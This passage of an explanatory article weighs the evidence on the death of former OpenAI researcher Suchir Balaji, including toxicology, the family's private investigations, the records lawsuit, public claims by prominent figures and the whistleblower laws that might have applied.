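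According to officials, nothing in the apartment had been disturbed. The Standard compared the family's claims with the body-camera footage, and Hoodline reports that the blood was largely in the bathroom, where Balaji died. That allows for some blood elsewhere, so Ramarao may have accurately described what she saw. But the footage is better evidence of the apartment's original condition, because officers recorded it before the parents or their consultants could inspect the rooms. Blood outside the bathroom could also have got there when people moved through the apartment or removed the body.

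An untidy apartment is weak evidence of a fight unless someone can say how it looked before. The hair could be stronger evidence if a laboratory linked it to a person who had no reason to be there, though hair can stay in a home long after a visitor leaves.

### Alcohol, amphetamine and GHB

The toxicology results are easy to misread because the laboratory was testing samples from a decomposing body. It warned that the condition of the blood might have reduced its ability to detect some substances. The OCME laboratory reported these main results:

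| Substance | Blood | Urine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol | 0.178% | 0.132% |
| Amphetamine | About 35 to 39 ng/mL | At least 50 ng/mL |
| GHB | About 54,000 to 67,000 ng/mL | Not reported |

The blood alcohol figure is more than twice California's usual legal limit for driving, 0.08%, but it may not be the level when he died, because bacteria and yeasts can ferment sugar in the body into alcohol after death. Urine normally contains very little sugar, so alcohol in urine is better evidence that a person had been drinking. Balaji had probably drunk some alcohol, but how much is uncertain. The level was higher in his blood than in his urine, which could mean that he drank shortly before he died or that some of the alcohol formed afterwards.

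A test for ethyl glucuronide, which the living body makes when it processes alcohol, could have helped to distinguish alcohol drunk before death from alcohol formed in the body afterward. The laboratory's list of tests did not include it.

The amphetamine level was low. The investigator found no medication in the apartment, and the report gives no source for the amphetamine. Its presence is weak evidence for either account of the death.

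The family has focused on GHB (gamma-hydroxybutyric acid), a sedative that some people take recreationally and criminals have used to incapacitate victims. If someone had drugged Balaji, that could explain why he had no injuries from a fight. But the body also makes small amounts of GHB, and levels can rise substantially after death as tissue breaks down. According to NewsNation, the medical examiner gave this explanation when asked about the GHB result, and the family was arranging private tests.

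Laboratories therefore use a higher threshold for the dead than for the living. The OCME laboratory usually reports GHB in blood above 5,000 ng/mL, but in death cases only above 50,000 ng/mL. The report does not explain the higher figure. Forensic toxicologists commonly use a threshold of about this size as a rule of thumb to avoid mistaking naturally formed GHB for a drug someone took, but some people who never took GHB have had more than that in their blood after death.

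Balaji's two approximate blood results for GHB were only 8% and 34% above the threshold. A similar level could make a living person drowsy or put them to sleep, so the results do not rule out drugging either. The urine evidence slightly favours decomposition, because people who take GHB usually have more of it in their urine than in their blood within an hour or two, and the laboratory did not report any in Balaji's urine. GHB could also be absent from his urine if he died very soon after taking it.

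The OCME did not test fluid from the eye, which would have been useful because decomposition usually affects it later than blood. It is reasonable to ask about the GHB, but the published results are poor evidence that anyone drugged him.

### What his family and his computer revealed about his state of mind

Balaji left no note, and his mother told the medical examiner's investigator that, as far as she knew, he had never expressed suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. His last text to her contained no complaints or concerns. His parents regard this as evidence against the suicide ruling. It is relevant, but many people who die by suicide leave no note, and some do not tell their families how they feel.

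Ramarao also told the investigator that her son had been under significant stress, had quit his job and was looking for another. The joint letter cited her statement as evidence for the ruling, but it adds only a little support because stress after leaving a job is common.

Balaji's parents describe a happy week. He turned 26 on 21 November and celebrated with friends on Catalina Island and in Los Angeles, Sampath reports. His father thought he seemed happy on the phone after the trip. NewsNation obtained building footage of him going out and coming back with food, and his parents said he looked normal in it. A person's mood in a phone call or short video is not a reliable guide to suicide risk, though his parents were judging someone they knew.

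The investigator also listed recent searches on Balaji's desktop computer about brain anatomy, including "Total Gray Matter Volume" and "White Matter". These searches are probably the weakest evidence the city cited. Both terms are ordinary in neuroscience, and Ramarao has said that her son was planning a non-profit that would combine neuroscience with machine learning. News reports that mention only "brain anatomy" make the searches sound more ominous than they are. The report gives no date or time for them.

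According to WeMoral, the Standard said Balaji had a history of depression and was taking antidepressants. The OCME laboratory tested for many common antidepressants and reported none, and the investigator found no medication. The blood was in poor condition, so the tests may have missed something, but the claim remains unconfirmed.

Ramarao told NewsNation that Balaji had written in his journal that he was a "credible threat because of New York Times". His parents take this as a sign that he was in danger. The quoted words show that he thought his criticism could hurt someone's interests, but they do not mention anyone threatening him.

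### Which of the family's reports are public

None of the family's four known expert reports appears to be public in full. The Standard obtained the three consultants' reports listed below. The parents were still citing the private autopsy in September 2025, according to NDTV's *Suchir Balaji's Mother New Charge* (2025).

| Report | What is publicly known about it |
| --- | --- |
| Private autopsy by Joseph Cohen | Second-hand accounts of an unusual bullet path and a bruise |
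| Bloodstain pattern analysis | The parents' claim that the blood suggests a struggle |
| Firearms consultant's observations | The consultant is based in Michigan; no detailed findings |
| Toxicologist's opinion | It concerns GHB; no detailed findings |

According to Hoodline, The Standard compared the experts' material with the footage and building records and found many of the family's main claims unsupported. Other pathologists need the experts' reports to check Cohen's reasoning, so the parents could help their case by publishing them, especially any photographs or tissue results that bear on the bruise.

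### How the two agencies worded their conclusions

The agencies' best-known sentences come from the joint letter, though some news reports attributed them to the OCME report. SFist (2025) quotes the medical examiner's office as finding "no evidence or information" that would support any conclusion other than suicide. The SFPD concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to find Mr. Balaji's death was the result of a homicide".

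The police sentence sounds weaker, and on its own it could be true even if there were some evidence of homicide. The two findings differ partly because the agencies have different jobs. The OCME had to choose the manner of death that best fitted the evidence, whereas detectives can close an investigation without proving suicide.

The police went further in another passage of the letter, quoted by India Currents, and reported that they, like the OCME, had found no evidence that Balaji died by any means other than suicide. So the contrast between the two agencies is not a sign that the police privately doubted the ruling.

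The SFPD closed the case and wrote that it would reopen the criminal investigation only if there was a basis for charging someone and the legal time limit had not expired. California has no time limit for prosecuting murder, so only the first condition matters. The parents would find it hard to meet because they would need strong evidence of a crime before the police would investigate further.

Rooney replied that the investigation was "far from complete" and that the family disagreed with some of the city's assumptions as well as its conclusions. He planned to ask for more material, including body-camera footage. Wang reports that by May 2026 the parents' immediate aim was to have the manner of death changed to undetermined, although they still hoped to prove homicide. To get that change, they would need to show only that the evidence does not favour suicide clearly enough, not that someone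 killed him.

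## The lawsuits, the campaign and the public controversy

Balaji's parents sued San Francisco two weeks before the city released its findings. In a petition filed on 31 January 2025, they accused the city of breaking the California Public Records Act by refusing their requests for information about their son's death.

### The public records suit

The Act gives anyone the right to see most documents that state and local agencies hold. If an agency refuses, the person who asked can go to a judge, who decides only whether the agency must release the documents, not how anyone died.

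Some descriptions made the case sound bigger than it was. KTVU's headline, *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death*, suggests a suit over the death itself, and SFist (2025) quoted a post in which Ramarao called it a suit "for cover up of death".

Ramarao told KQED that the city's refusal to release the report made a cover-up more obvious. The refusal is weak evidence of one, because medical examiners often wait weeks for lab results before finishing a report. Rooney, the family's lawyer, complained with better reason that the city had called the investigation closed without releasing a report, then said it could not release one because the investigation was open.

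In their petition, the parents also alleged that Ramarao told an OCME representative that her son was a whistleblower who had appeared in The New York Times. They said the representative declined to ask anything further and gave her the keys to the apartment. If that is accurate, the office did not pursue an obvious line of inquiry at the start. It would also have given up control of the apartment, making anything the parents' consultants later found there harder to rely on.

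The petition also put part of Joseph Cohen's private autopsy on the public record. KTVU quotes it as describing the wound as "atypical and uncommon in suicides". Rooney has described the wound in milder terms.

The city does not seem to have publicly named the exemption it relied on, but Rooney's account fits the Act's exemption for law enforcement investigation files. He argued that the family had a legal right to see the police records if the case was closed, but the California Supreme Court held in *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993) that the exemption continues after an investigation ends. Agencies must still disclose certain basic facts.

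On 14 February the city released the joint letter and the OCME report, but not the full police report the parents had asked for. Schwartz and Garfinkle describe the letter as a response to the lawsuit, which suggests that the suit got the family at least a written explanation.

The parents later dropped the case, according to Silverman, who gives neither a date nor a reason. Their decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the city should have released more information, and no evidence about how Balaji died.

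### How the ruling could change

The OCME can amend its own ruling, so the parents' most direct way to get a finding of "undetermined" is to give the office new evidence and ask it to reconsider. Cohen's full report would be an obvious piece to include.

California law also allows a medical examiner to hold an inquest, a hearing at which witnesses give evidence about a death. The examiner must hold one if certain officials ask, including the state attorney general, the district attorney and the police chief. A family cannot force an inquest, but it can lobby one of these officials to request one.

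The parents could also ask a court for a writ of mandate, which orders an official to carry out a legal duty. This would be difficult because judges are reluctant to overrule an official on a question of judgement. The parents would probably have to show that the OCME had abused its discretion. A disagreement between two pathologists would not usually be enough, and the OCME could cite the locked door and the entry records as well as the autopsy.

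Changing the official manner of death from suicide to undetermined would make it easier for the parents to argue that the investigation was incomplete, but it would not require the police to reopen the case.

### Two months without a report

When news of Balaji's death broke in mid-December 2024, the OCME told CNBC that the manner of death was suicide (Fortune, 2024). The public then waited two months for the evidence behind that conclusion. Schwartz and Garfinkle thought the parents' campaign had partly caused the speculation that followed, and that police silence had made it worse.

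In comments to The Mercury News, journalism ethicist Subramaniam Vincent also pointed to the lack of a police response and said of the parents, "They want answers." His comments appear in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Fuels ‘Conspiracy Theory’ Boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson*.

Officials said little, and what they did say caused confusion. In January 2025 a news report said that the police were still investigating. Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, responded on X, "I am relieved to see this case reopened." Because the report described an ongoing investigation, not a reopened one, her post could easily have led people to think the police had changed their minds.

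Ramarao gave the public far more detail than the city did. According to Futurism's *Grief and Justice*, posts from an account that appeared to be hers said the family had hired a private investigator and paid for a second autopsy. The posts also said that someone had ransacked the apartment, that there were signs of a struggle, and that the private autopsy "doesn't confirm cause of death stated by police".

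That last claim confuses the cause of death with the manner. Cohen disagrees with the OCME over evidence about who fired the shot, but he is not known to dispute that a gunshot killed Balaji. Many people who saw the post would reasonably have taken it to mean that an independent doctor had contradicted the whole official account. Hoodline reports that one of Ramarao's posts drew millions of views.

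### Musk, Carlson and Khanna

Elon Musk, who owns X, replied to Ramarao in December 2024, "This doesn't seem like a suicide." He had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with Sam Altman and started a rival company, xAI, and he was suing OpenAI at the time. He had a strong interest in damaging the company and has not disclosed any first-hand knowledge of the death, though neither fact makes him wrong.

The broadcaster Tucker Carlson published a 66-minute interview with Ramarao in January 2025, in which she said that her son had been murdered. The Week's *How did Suchir Balaji die?* (2025) reproduces part of Carlson's post promoting the interview, in which he wrote that Balaji had worked for Altman until deciding that Altman was "committing crimes". This exaggerates what Balaji said. Authors and publishers are making his copyright argument in civil suits, which can lead to damages but not to prison.

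Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, was more careful. WeMoral quotes him calling for a "full and transparent investigation". He offered Ramarao his help and later told The Mercury News that, after speaking to her, he believed there were "unanswered questions". That was a fair description in mid-January, before the city published its report. The newspaper's headline grouped him with Musk and Carlson, though he had not said that anyone killed Balaji.

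These statements gave the family's account apparent supporters as different as a technology billionaire, a conservative broadcaster and a Democratic congressman, but they added almost no evidence. Musk was replying to Ramarao, Carlson had interviewed her and Khanna had talked to her, so all three were mostly passing on her account.

Silverman found that Democratic politicians seemed to lose interest after the police closed the case in February 2025. Neither Khanna's office nor Fielder's answered his questions about their earlier statements. Since the case closed, most of the parents' prominent support has come from the political right. Silverman thinks the parents had little choice but to accept help from whoever would listen. He also reports that someone created a cryptocurrency token in Balaji's name and claimed to be supporting the family's cause.

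### What OpenAI and Altman have said

OpenAI has said little about the death. In a statement on 16 January 2025, quoted by KTVU, the company called Balaji a "valued member" of its team and said its employees were "still heartbroken by his passing".

Carlson asked Altman about the death in a September 2025 interview and called it "definitely murder". Altman expressed sympathy for the family and said it looked like a suicide to him. The OCME's report was public by then, and Altman has not claimed to know anything beyond it about how Balaji died.

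Silverman thought Altman seemed evasive, and the clip spread widely among people who already suspected OpenAI. Altman's manner is very poor evidence either way, because most people would be uncomfortable if an interviewer brought up the death of a former employee and called it murder. Musk responded to the interview on X, writing, "He was murdered." No public evidence connects Altman or anyone else at OpenAI with Balaji's death.

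### The call for an FBI investigation

The parents wanted an agency from outside San Francisco to take over the investigation. Ramarao told KQED in January 2025 that an "unbiased investigation" by the FBI would serve the family best. An FBI investigation has remained their main demand.

Local police and prosecutors handle most suspicious deaths in the United States, and the FBI needs a federal crime to investigate. The parents' theory would fit one such crime, killing someone to stop them from testifying in a federal court case, because The New York Times's suit against OpenAI is in federal court. But investigators would need some evidence, beyond the fact that Balaji might have testified, that someone killed him and did so to prevent his testimony.

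The FBI does not appear to have answered the request publicly. Wang reports that one of the family's private investigators is a former FBI agent, but that does not mean the bureau is involved. As of late May 2026, no authority had publicly linked Balaji's criticism of OpenAI to his death, according to NRI Pulse's *Parents Intensify Fight Over OpenAI Whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s Death* (2026).

The parents have made that link themselves, telling NewsNation that someone murdered their son because he "knew too much" about AI development. Ramarao told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David part of her reasoning, which was that Altman was the only person Balaji had ever been unhappy about. She concluded, "So Suchir knew something." She is a good source on whether her son disliked his former boss, but his dislike doesn't show that he knew a dangerous secret, and nothing in his essay or interviews points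 to one.

The timing of Balaji's death, about a month after he publicly criticized a powerful company, has probably persuaded more people than any particular claim about what he knew. Silverman compares it with the death of John Barnett, a former Boeing employee found dead in March 2024 partway through testifying against the company. Many people immediately suspected that Barnett had been murdered, but the physical evidence, his family's comments and a long note indicated that he had probably killed himself.

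Barnett's case shows that the timing of a death can be misleading. He died even closer to his testimony than Balaji did, and the suspicion that he was murdered still seems to have been wrong. His case cannot explain Balaji's death, though, because Balaji left no note and had not begun to testify.

### The campaign in 2026

By May 2026 the parents were treating the case as full-time work. Silverman reports that they had been through about half a dozen lawyers, and Hoodline says they had spent significant sums on consultants. They had also backed a ballot measure against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

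That spring they attended the Oakland trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk argued that the company had betrayed its founding purpose as a non-profit, and the case did not concern Balaji's death. Ramarao told Wang that they went to support Musk and to raise awareness of their son's case. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

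The parents have also set up a foundation in Balaji's name and plan to offer scholarships. WeMoral says the foundation runs a whistleblower defence fund and a research project on AI and fair use, and that it held its first summit in San Francisco in July 2025. In May 2026 the parents said they would spend time in Washington, D.C., pressing for whistleblower protections and better governance of AI.

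They have been more guarded with some journalists. Ramarao declined to speak to Silverman and wrote to him that when people pushed the family to give evidence, "it doesn't seem safe to get engaged". Her caution is understandable if she believes a killer is free, but it makes the family's claims harder for outsiders to check. The official ruling does not appear to have changed since May.

### Would the law have protected him?

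Ramarao wants protection for people who report on companies and for court witnesses. Whistleblower laws mostly stop employers from punishing workers for making a report, for example by firing or demoting them, and do not provide bodyguards. Balaji had already resigned when he spoke to the Times, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI retaliated against him.

Balaji's main legal protection under California law in 2024 was Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It covers workers who reasonably believe their employer is breaking the law and report it to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. An internal complaint that OpenAI was infringing copyright could have qualified. The section does not mention newspapers, so it was much less likely to cover his interview.

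It probably helped him more that he revealed no confidential information. A company can sue a former employee for leaking trade secrets, but it is hard to sue one for giving an opinion about fair use. Speaking out had been riskier earlier, when OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements that barred criticism of the company and put their shares at risk. WeMoral recounts that OpenAI backed down after former employees objected. The reversal came in May 2024, three months before Balaji left.

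Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, told Silverman that AI workers find their rights "particularly unclear and confusing". For instance, they may not know whether the law protects them if they warn about harm that has not happened yet, or about something dangerous but legal.

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with others in May 2025 to fill some of these gaps. It would ban retaliation against people who report AI security flaws, serious dangers to the public or violations of federal law in developing AI. People who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue for their jobs back, lost pay and damages. Companies could not make workers sign these rights away.

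The bill was still in committee in April 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

California already has its own law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect employees of frontier AI developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

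| | A report inside the company or to the government that training broke copyright law | The same claim in a newspaper interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1102.5 (in force in 2024) | Probably protected | Not clearly protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Probably protected | Not clearly protected |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Not protected | Not protected |

Neither of the newer measures would clearly have covered what Balaji did. The federal bill would have given him a stronger claim if he had first complained to his managers or a federal agency. SB 53 would not have helped, because he worked on training data and his complaint was about copyright.

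It is also doubtful that his case inspired either measure. WeMoral says the case helped drive the federal bill, but also that Grassley's office cited earlier departures from OpenAI and an open letter that AI workers published in June 2024, before Balaji went public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, does not appear to have cited Balaji either.

SB 53 is most likely to help safety staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. Later that month, 20 House Democrats asked Altman in a letter to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The researchers' jobs were much closer than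 Balaji's to those SB 53 covers, but whether it protects them depends on what they reported and to whom.
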